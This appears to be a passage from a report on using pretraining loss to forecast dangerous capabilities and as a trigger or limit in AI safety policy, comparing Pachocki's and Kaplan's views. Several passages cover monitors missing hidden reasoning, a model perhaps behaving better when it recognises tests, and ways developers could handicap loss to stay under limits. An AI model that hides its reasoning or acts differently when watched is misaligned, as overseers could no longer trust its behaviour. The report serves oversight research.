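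A gentler version with the penalty in the right place cut the error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. This result is more modest but more believable, though it comes from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and a score based on the first word of each reply. Such a forecast applies only to the retrained model, so it is more useful for making a product safer than for learning what the original model could do.

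### Fine-tuning weaker models to predict stronger ones

Researchers need a different kind of evidence to forecast an ability that no model yet shows. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) obtained such evidence by fine-tuning, which here means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Models that scored at chance when prompted often did better than chance after fine-tuning. The ability still appeared at a particular pretraining loss, but fine-tuning raised that threshold, so less capable models showed the ability. Fine-tuning on more examples raised the threshold further.

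They described the score at pretraining loss L as a flat line followed by a slope:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. Fine-tuning on D examples shifts E according to what they call an emergence law:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

They estimate k, α and C from many fine-tuning runs, then set D, the number of fine-tuning examples, to the handful that normally fit in a prompt. Suppose an ability appears at a loss of 2.10 after fine-tuning on 6,400 examples, at 2.00 with 1,600 and at 1.90 with 400. Each fourfold cut in examples lowers the threshold by 0.10. Three more cuts would leave about six examples and put the threshold for an ordinary prompted model at 1.60. A developer could make this prediction using models whose loss had never fallen below 1.85.

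Snell and colleagues fitted the law to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one on all four tests. They then removed the most capable copies to see how early they could have made a successful prediction.

| Test | Extra compute between the last model used and the first with the ability | Equivalent time at fivefold growth a year |
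|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1.9 times | 5 months |

The times in the table use the growth rate for training compute that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Better algorithms would shorten these times. The method was also somewhat erratic. On GSM8K, one prediction narrowly failed even though an earlier one, made with weaker models, had succeeded.

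An error of 0.1 nats also matters more as loss approaches its floor. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling law, the 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier would need about 300 times as much compute to lower its loss by that amount. A frontier developer would therefore need predictions with a much smaller error.

Snell and colleagues also predicted at what size models would begin to solve APPS, a set of programming problems that Llama 2 models almost never solved. They estimated that a model trained on the same data would need about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this estimate because the largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion.

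Forecasts based on fine-tuning have an advantage over a simple loss threshold when the training text changes. Snell and colleagues compared two series of models trained on different text, measuring loss on the same held-out web pages. The newer series became able to answer MMLU questions at a higher loss than the older series did, and the emergence law predicted this from the small models alone.

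Applying this fine-tuning method to a dangerous task would be harder, because it would require collecting hundreds of good examples of the task and deliberately training models to do it, which would create a hazard. Fine-tuning on one task may also be less effective for agents that must combine many skills. But if fine-tuning gives a weak model a dangerous ability, that is already a warning, because anyone with access to the model's parameters could do the same.

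### A sign inside the network

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, compares two ways of estimating the chance of a very rare output. One uses sampling that favours the rare output, and the other extrapolates from the network's internal activity. Howe also uses internal signs, but to forecast when a network will gain an ability during training.

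The ability is copying from an earlier passage, and researchers already knew how small transformers do it. Suppose a text mentions "Mara Quill" and later repeats "Mara". In the first layer, a component called a previous-token head has marked "Quill" as the token after "Mara". In the next layer, an induction head uses that mark to locate "Quill" and predict it. The induction head can't do this without the previous-token head, which is therefore a precursor of copying.

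Howe set an alarm to go off when attention to the previous token passed a fixed level. In the 30 small transformers described earlier, the alarm went off between 825 and 1,125 steps before the ability appeared. The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of the training time up to then, while the best loss threshold gave 50 steps. But the two signals were equally good at ranking the runs by when they gained the ability.

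This is why Howe calls the loss signal a nowcast, which detects something already happening, rather than a forecast. Wet pavements would show almost perfectly the order in which rain reached different towns, but would give no advance warning of it. A high correlation between loss and the arrival of an ability is therefore weak evidence that loss can give early warning, unless the researchers also report the lead time.

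Howe also checked for false alarms by training 15 networks that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on the same artificial language without any repeated passages, and five had only one layer, which is too few for the two-step mechanism. The precursor alarm did not go off in any of them.

Howe then designed a harder language in which knowing the previous token helped with ordinary prediction as well as copying. The precursor now formed in every network, and the alarm went off in all 10 runs where copying was impossible. All ten false alarms disappeared when the alarm required some early improvement at copying itself together with the precursor.

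| Signal | Language | Rank correlation | Median lead, in steps | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best loss threshold | Simple | 0.977 | 50 | Not reported |
| Precursor | Simple | 0.977 | 975 | 0 of 15 |
| Precursor | Harder | Not reported | Not reported | 10 of 10 |
| Precursor and early copying | Harder | 1.000 | 1,900 | 0 of 10 |

Real dangers probably resemble the harder language. The components a model needs to attack a computer system are likely to be useful for ordinary programming too, so they would form whether or not the model was about to become dangerous. Across all the experiments, Howe counts 33 blocked runs with no false alarms from the appropriate signal. By the rule of three, that still allows a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

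Howe also fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on new networks. The rule predicted a 300-step window in which copying would appear. The prediction was right in all 10 runs with a wider network and fewer repetitions, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

But halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the network, made the gap between precursor and ability 2.3 times as long, so a fixed lead of 975 steps would have been wrong. The gap was more stable as a proportion. Across 80 runs, copying appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off, so if the alarm went off at step 5,000, copying would be due at about step 5,950. This revised rule was right in all five runs of a further test, though nobody knows why the proportion is so regular.

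### From a known mechanism to an unknown danger

The precursor also appeared before copying in larger models that other organisations trained. One OLMo-2 checkpoint had the previous-token head but could not yet copy. In five versions of Pythia, the precursor usually gave earlier warning than loss, although loss also gave some warning, more than Howe had expected. All five learned to copy after about the same amount of text, so comparing them could not show whether the method predicts differences between runs.

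Promising signals failed in other experiments by Howe, which used networks that first memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule, a pattern called grokking. One statistical sign seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it set off false alarms in a planned follow-up and turned out to detect mostly the changes Howe had made to the training. Another forecaster, tuned to avoid false alarms, gave no useful warning once the training method changed.

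The successful forecasts all concern one ability in very small models, and researchers already knew its mechanism. No one has identified a similar precursor for planning a cyberattack or manipulating a person. Methods for finding hidden breakthroughs in the loss might suggest candidates, but researchers would have to show that each one precedes the dangerous capability in particular and not just general improvement.

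A frontier developer also usually trains each large model only once, so it has no set of 30 runs on which to measure the usual lead time. Howe suggests measuring false alarms at larger scales by training models that are blocked from learning the ability, for example by removing the text they could learn it from. This is possible in principle but expensive, and it requires knowing what the ability depends on, which is easiest to learn from a model that already has it.

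## Can loss serve as a trigger for testing or as a limit on development?

Even if loss can't predict when a particular danger will arise, developers can use it to decide when to act. They could use it as a trigger, testing a model whenever its loss has fallen by a set amount. Or they could use it as a limit, agreeing not to train a model below a certain loss until they have met some safety condition. An unnecessary test wastes a few days of work, whereas an unnecessary halt could delay a company by months and let a competitor overtake it. A crude measure is therefore good enough for a trigger if it prompts tests often enough, but a limit needs a measure that competitors trust and can't easily manipulate.

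### Testing at intervals of effective compute

Developers have used triggers for testing since 2023, but have stated them in effective compute rather than loss. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through a training run. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to test after every twofold increase. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, testers would first fine-tune the model for the dangerous ability, which makes a hidden ability easier to find.

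Gundlach and colleagues cite fivefold yearly growth in training compute. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about ten months and a twofold increase about five. Better algorithms shorten both times.

To work out effective compute, a developer needs a way to convert better algorithms into extra compute, and loss provides one. The developer first fits a curve to models trained with an older method, using compute C as the only input:

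L = E + k·C^−γ

A newer model with loss L then has the effective compute that the older method would have needed to reach the same loss:

C_eff = (k / (L − E))^(1/γ)

The answer depends on which estimate of the floor E the developer uses. For the 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, the table shows how far loss must fall, in nats per token, to count as each increase.

| Increase in effective compute | Fall in loss, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit | Fall in loss, 2022 fit |
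|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Fourfold | 0.034 | 0.044 |

A fall in loss of 0.034 would set off a fourfold trigger under the later fit but not under the earlier one. This difference is a minor problem for a trigger, because a developer can use the smaller of the two thresholds and test slightly too often.

Anthropic's 2023 policy also included a safety margin. The company aimed to set its warning levels so that a model would reach them with a sixth of the effective compute that a dangerous model would need. If a model was just below the warning level at one test, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous amount.

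### What a loss trigger would miss

The main weakness of a loss trigger is that post-training can make a model much more capable without setting it off. A rule to test models every time their loss fell by 0.02 would not have required OpenAI to test o1 or o3, whose losses were almost the same as GPT-4o's.

In a more recent example, two of Anthropic's 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5, which was released about two months later, have the same loss of 0.250 on Anthropic's scale, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Yet Fable 5 scored about nine points higher on Anthropic's capability index.

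As a backup, the 2023 policy also required tests every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. By Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the interval was six months, and the company measured the fourfold increase on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks. This change tied the trigger less to average loss and more to the dangers themselves.

Both companies have since relied less on compute intervals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, centres on published risk reports, with rules for their timing, contents and external review. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it wants tests it can run more often. If a model reaches what OpenAI calls High capability in a dangerous area, safeguards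 must be ready before deployment. If it reaches Critical capability, safeguards must also cover development.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives another reason for the 2025 revision. Until then, the company had been reassured by its models' limitations that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. A late test does little harm while a model is far from dangerous, but the timing of tests matters much more once the company can no longer rely on those limitations.

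Developers who sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) must define points during a model's life at which they will run lighter tests, but they can choose the triggers themselves. The Code's examples include elapsed time, training compute and stage of development. Loss is not among them, but the list is open, so a developer could add it.

A loss trigger can also fail to detect changes in the training text. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are still behind the leaders, sensibly uses two checks. The developer checks its best models against a threshold for general capability, and separately checks that it has not trained them on unusual amounts of biological data. Failing either check triggers stricter safety measures. METR sets the threshold scores cautiously because it considers simple benchmarks only an approximate proxy for risky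 capabilities. A loss threshold could replace the general benchmark here, but the developer would still need to check the training data.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

In the post from OpenAI, Pachocki goes further than triggers and proposes an industry standard that would specify a first limit on development and what developers must achieve before they cross it. The condition would be a concrete advance in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then agree on a second limit, and so on.

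The urgency comes from Pachocki's forecast about research rather than from a particular weapon or attack. Pachocki thinks that AI could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, much as it recently did in mathematics, and that work on alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up. Such advances would show up in the loss whether people or machines made them. A developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

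According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki has not yet set a first limit or a date. Pachocki does want developers to agree, before anyone uses a model in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, on how to evaluate such models and how to challenge the safety arguments for them.

Pachocki lists four difficulties. Developers use different test sets and training mixtures, so their losses are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not reflect advances made after pretraining, and the lowest value it can reach is unknown.

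The unknown floor makes it hard to space a series of limits. If each limit allowed a fourfold increase in effective compute, successive limits would fall by 0.034, 0.027 and then 0.021 nats on Besiroglu and colleagues' fit. Equal steps in loss would therefore permit larger and larger increases in effective compute. Developers could avoid this problem by setting one limit at a time and choosing the next after studying the models that reached the current one.

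Perplexity is not a real task, but this matters less if loss is used as a limit than if it is used as an alarm. A speed limit lowers the risk of many kinds of accident without predicting any of them. Similarly, a limit on loss could give safety research more time even if nobody knew which ability would come next. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) take this view in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They already want AI progress to slow down because of weak security and inadequate methods of control, so they don't need to know the loss at which danger begins. Someone who thinks current progress is safe would need much better evidence for any particular limit.

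### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan shares the goal of avoiding uncontrolled self-improvement by AI, but objects to basing a limit on loss. Kaplan first argues that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. 机器之心 adds that, in METR's analysis of OpenAI's curve, loss fell several times faster from early 2026, but the capability index did not speed up by nearly as much. A given fall in loss therefore does not produce a fixed gain in capability, even at one company.

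This objection shows that a limit on loss is incomplete, but the limit could still help because post-training can achieve more with a better base model. Larsen and colleagues make this point, but they also consider it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems without breaking the limit.

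Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily manipulate loss. Developers usually take smaller training steps near the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. They could change that schedule, add a second training objective, or format text differently from the test set. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks changes like these could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. They would cost almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. But a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it to lower a score on a capability index.

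A developer could make some of these changes without intending to cheat. For example, it might have good technical reasons to adopt text diffusion, in which a model refines many tokens at once instead of predicting them in order. Often the developer can calculate only an upper bound on such a model's loss, so the model would look worse than it is.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI more dangerous. Developers might apply far more reinforcement learning to a smaller base model, or move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy training can strengthen that behaviour.

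As evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through post-training in the same period. Automated audits scored each model on misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores fell as the base models became larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests and may have behaved better for that reason. The evidence is also indirect, because the four models differ mainly in the strength of their base models, whereas the objection concerns what happens when developers increase reinforcement learning. A more direct test would be to train one base model with several different amounts of reinforcement learning and audit each version.

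Stronger base models also pose a risk because monitors can't see the reasoning they do without writing it out. OpenAI reported that even GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow. Kaplan acknowledges this problem and says Claude Mythos 5.1 controls what it writes in its reasoning better than earlier models. But Kaplan expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch, and considers unrestricted reinforcement learning the greater risk. Which risk is greater is still an open empirical question, but a limit on loss is much more attractive if hidden reasoning is the main threat.

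### The combination Kaplan prefers

Kaplan would keep loss as an early-warning tool and combine it with other measurements. Faisal lists a capability index measured after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to 机器之心, this last measure would include how involved people remain.

Kaplan also wants independent evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Developers would also wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this waiting period. It requires no measure of capability once everyone agrees which models count, but the wait is as long for a small advance as for a large one.

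Pachocki's limits would also use "other measurements", so the disagreement with Pachocki is narrower than it looks. Both sides would measure loss, and the main question is whether a low loss alone should be enough to stop a training run. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of model development done by AI and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance figures.

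If a developer must stop when any one of several measurements crosses its limit, each added measurement closes a loophole but could also stop a harmless model. If the developer must stop only when all of them cross their limits, it can continue by manipulating whichever one is easiest to keep within its limit, and loss would be an obvious choice.

### A model that never writes Z

Larsen and colleagues illustrate the problem of manipulation with a model that never outputs the letter Z because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. A single Z in the test text then makes both the average loss and the perplexity infinite. The model could still be extremely capable, since it could nearly always choose other words.

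Anyone would notice an infinite loss, but a smaller increase could pass for an ordinary result. Suppose 1 token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the developer lowers the probability the model gives those tokens to one in a trillion. The loss on each is then 27.6 nats instead of, say, 1 nat, and the average loss rises by about 0.027. If OpenAI's figures are in nats, that is nearly the whole difference between GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, and the company's unreleased November model, at 0.732, so a developer could make one generation of models look like the previous one.

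Larsen and colleagues propose that technically skilled auditors read the training code and data. The auditors could also train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. In the example, a little training on ordinary text would teach the model to use Z again, and its loss would drop sharply. A limit could therefore apply to the lowest loss an auditor reaches with a fixed amount of extra training.

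Some cases are harder to judge because they involve no obvious trick. Larsen and colleagues ask how an auditor should treat a model trained to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words, or one whose training data worsens its perplexity in a way that is hard to undo. They still think that most serious manipulation would be discovered and that developers could then improve the standard. This hope is reasonable if the first limit leaves a wide margin, but less so if a single undetected violation could be catastrophic.

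Developers have less reason to manipulate loss when it serves as a trigger than when it serves as a limit, since reaching a trigger only leads to a test. But a company in a hurry to release a model might still want to avoid the delay from testing.

### Progress that waits behind the limit

While a limit holds, researchers can keep finding better training methods in small experiments without using them in a large run. Larsen and colleagues call these unused improvements an overhang. If the limit ends, or one company breaks it, models could improve very quickly. Someone could also steal or leak the methods.

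A pause in training large models could make it harder to see a danger coming. OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, according to Cotra and Denain's fit. If developers stopped at 0.76 for six months while research continued to yield gains at that rate, the next large model could have a loss of about 0.68, at the far end of the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities. Testers would have no models with losses in between, in which they might have seen an ability partly formed. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because researchers learn a lot from large runs and would have to do without them.

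Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing AI creates a similar overhang, meaning the potential for faster progress once the slowdown ends. If companies move computers from capability research to safety research, they can later move them back. If they delay using finished models, more capable models build up in the meantime. An overhang makes a pause harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and developers can reduce the overhang by lifting the limit gradually. Pachocki's version of the limit creates a somewhat smaller overhang because it lets post-training continue, but that is also its largest loophole.

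They think the proposal would do good on balance, but that other plans would do more good. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. That restriction would be far harder to check, because a company can easily hide small experiments among its other work.

### Comparing one laboratory with another

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but the losses are on different scales, so they don't show which model predicts text better.

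One way around this is to limit each company relative to its own past models. thezvi accepts that, at first, a company's progress within its own family of models matters more than comparisons with rivals. But if each company could go only 5% below the loss of its best released model, Anthropic's limit would be about 0.225, which its best unreleased model has already reached. OpenAI's limit would be about 0.723, slightly below the loss of its own best unreleased model. A 5% fall also represents more progress for a company closer to its floor, and a company that started behind would have to stay behind.

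A common limit on loss requires a shared test set. thezvi quotes Suleyman's warning that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test set was a special case and that the industry will need other test sets. Larsen and colleagues expect that a third party could create a shared one fairly easily. It should cover many subjects, so that a model trained mostly on code gains no special advantage. Testers should report loss in bits per byte and give every model the same amount of preceding text.

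The test set should be secret, partly because a developer subject to a loss limit would want its loss to look high, and could train a model to recognise the test documents and predict them badly. Test designers usually worry about the opposite, that developers will train on the questions and score too well. Secrecy prevents developers from targeting the test documents, but it doesn't prevent a general handicap like the missing Z.

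Someone also has to make sure that developers submit their best models, though Pachocki doesn't specify who in the post. In August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, while Fable 5.1, released that month, had a loss of 0.248. An auditor who saw only released models would have underestimated the company's progress. Auditors need access to base models as soon as pretraining ends, including those the company never plans to sell.

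### Loss compared with training compute

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute instead. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, above which a developer has extra safety duties. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. These thresholds work as triggers, since a developer that crosses one may continue as long as it meets the duties.

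Compute has practical advantages over loss. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and an inspector can check it against records of chips and electricity. Measuring it requires no test set, and suppressing a letter in a model's output doesn't change it.

But compute does not reflect improvements in algorithms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that some Claude models that used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in 2026 advanced the frontier. According to IT之家, he concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some highly capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower threshold might cover more of its models than of theirs.

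Lowering a compute threshold helps only for a while. Suppose better algorithms triple the value of each operation every year. After two years, a run of 10²⁵ operations would achieve what 9 × 10²⁵ achieved at the start, and the threshold would not reflect any of that gain. Kaplan suggests that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run, even with no restriction on its research. Computing power would still matter a great deal for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

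Loss therefore measures a base model's strength better than compute does, but compute is harder to fake. A regulator could use a low compute threshold to decide which developers must report, then ask those developers for their losses. The regulator could also check the reported losses against compute. If a company used three times as much compute as before and reported no improvement in loss, an auditor would have good reason to investigate whether it had secretly handicapped the model.

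### Staying under the limit with a dangerous model

A limit on general progress can be set without identifying a specific danger, but it gives little protection against dangers that a developer can create without general progress. A model trained on extra hazardous text, as in the earlier example, could stay below any compute threshold and above any loss limit while learning far more about the hazardous subject.

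Detecting that hazard would require measuring loss on text about the subject, checking the training data for it, or testing the model directly. Skills learned after pretraining would also need targeted checks like these, because a developer could stop pretraining at a loss of 0.76, spend the next six months training the model to find and exploit software flaws, and comply with the limit throughout.
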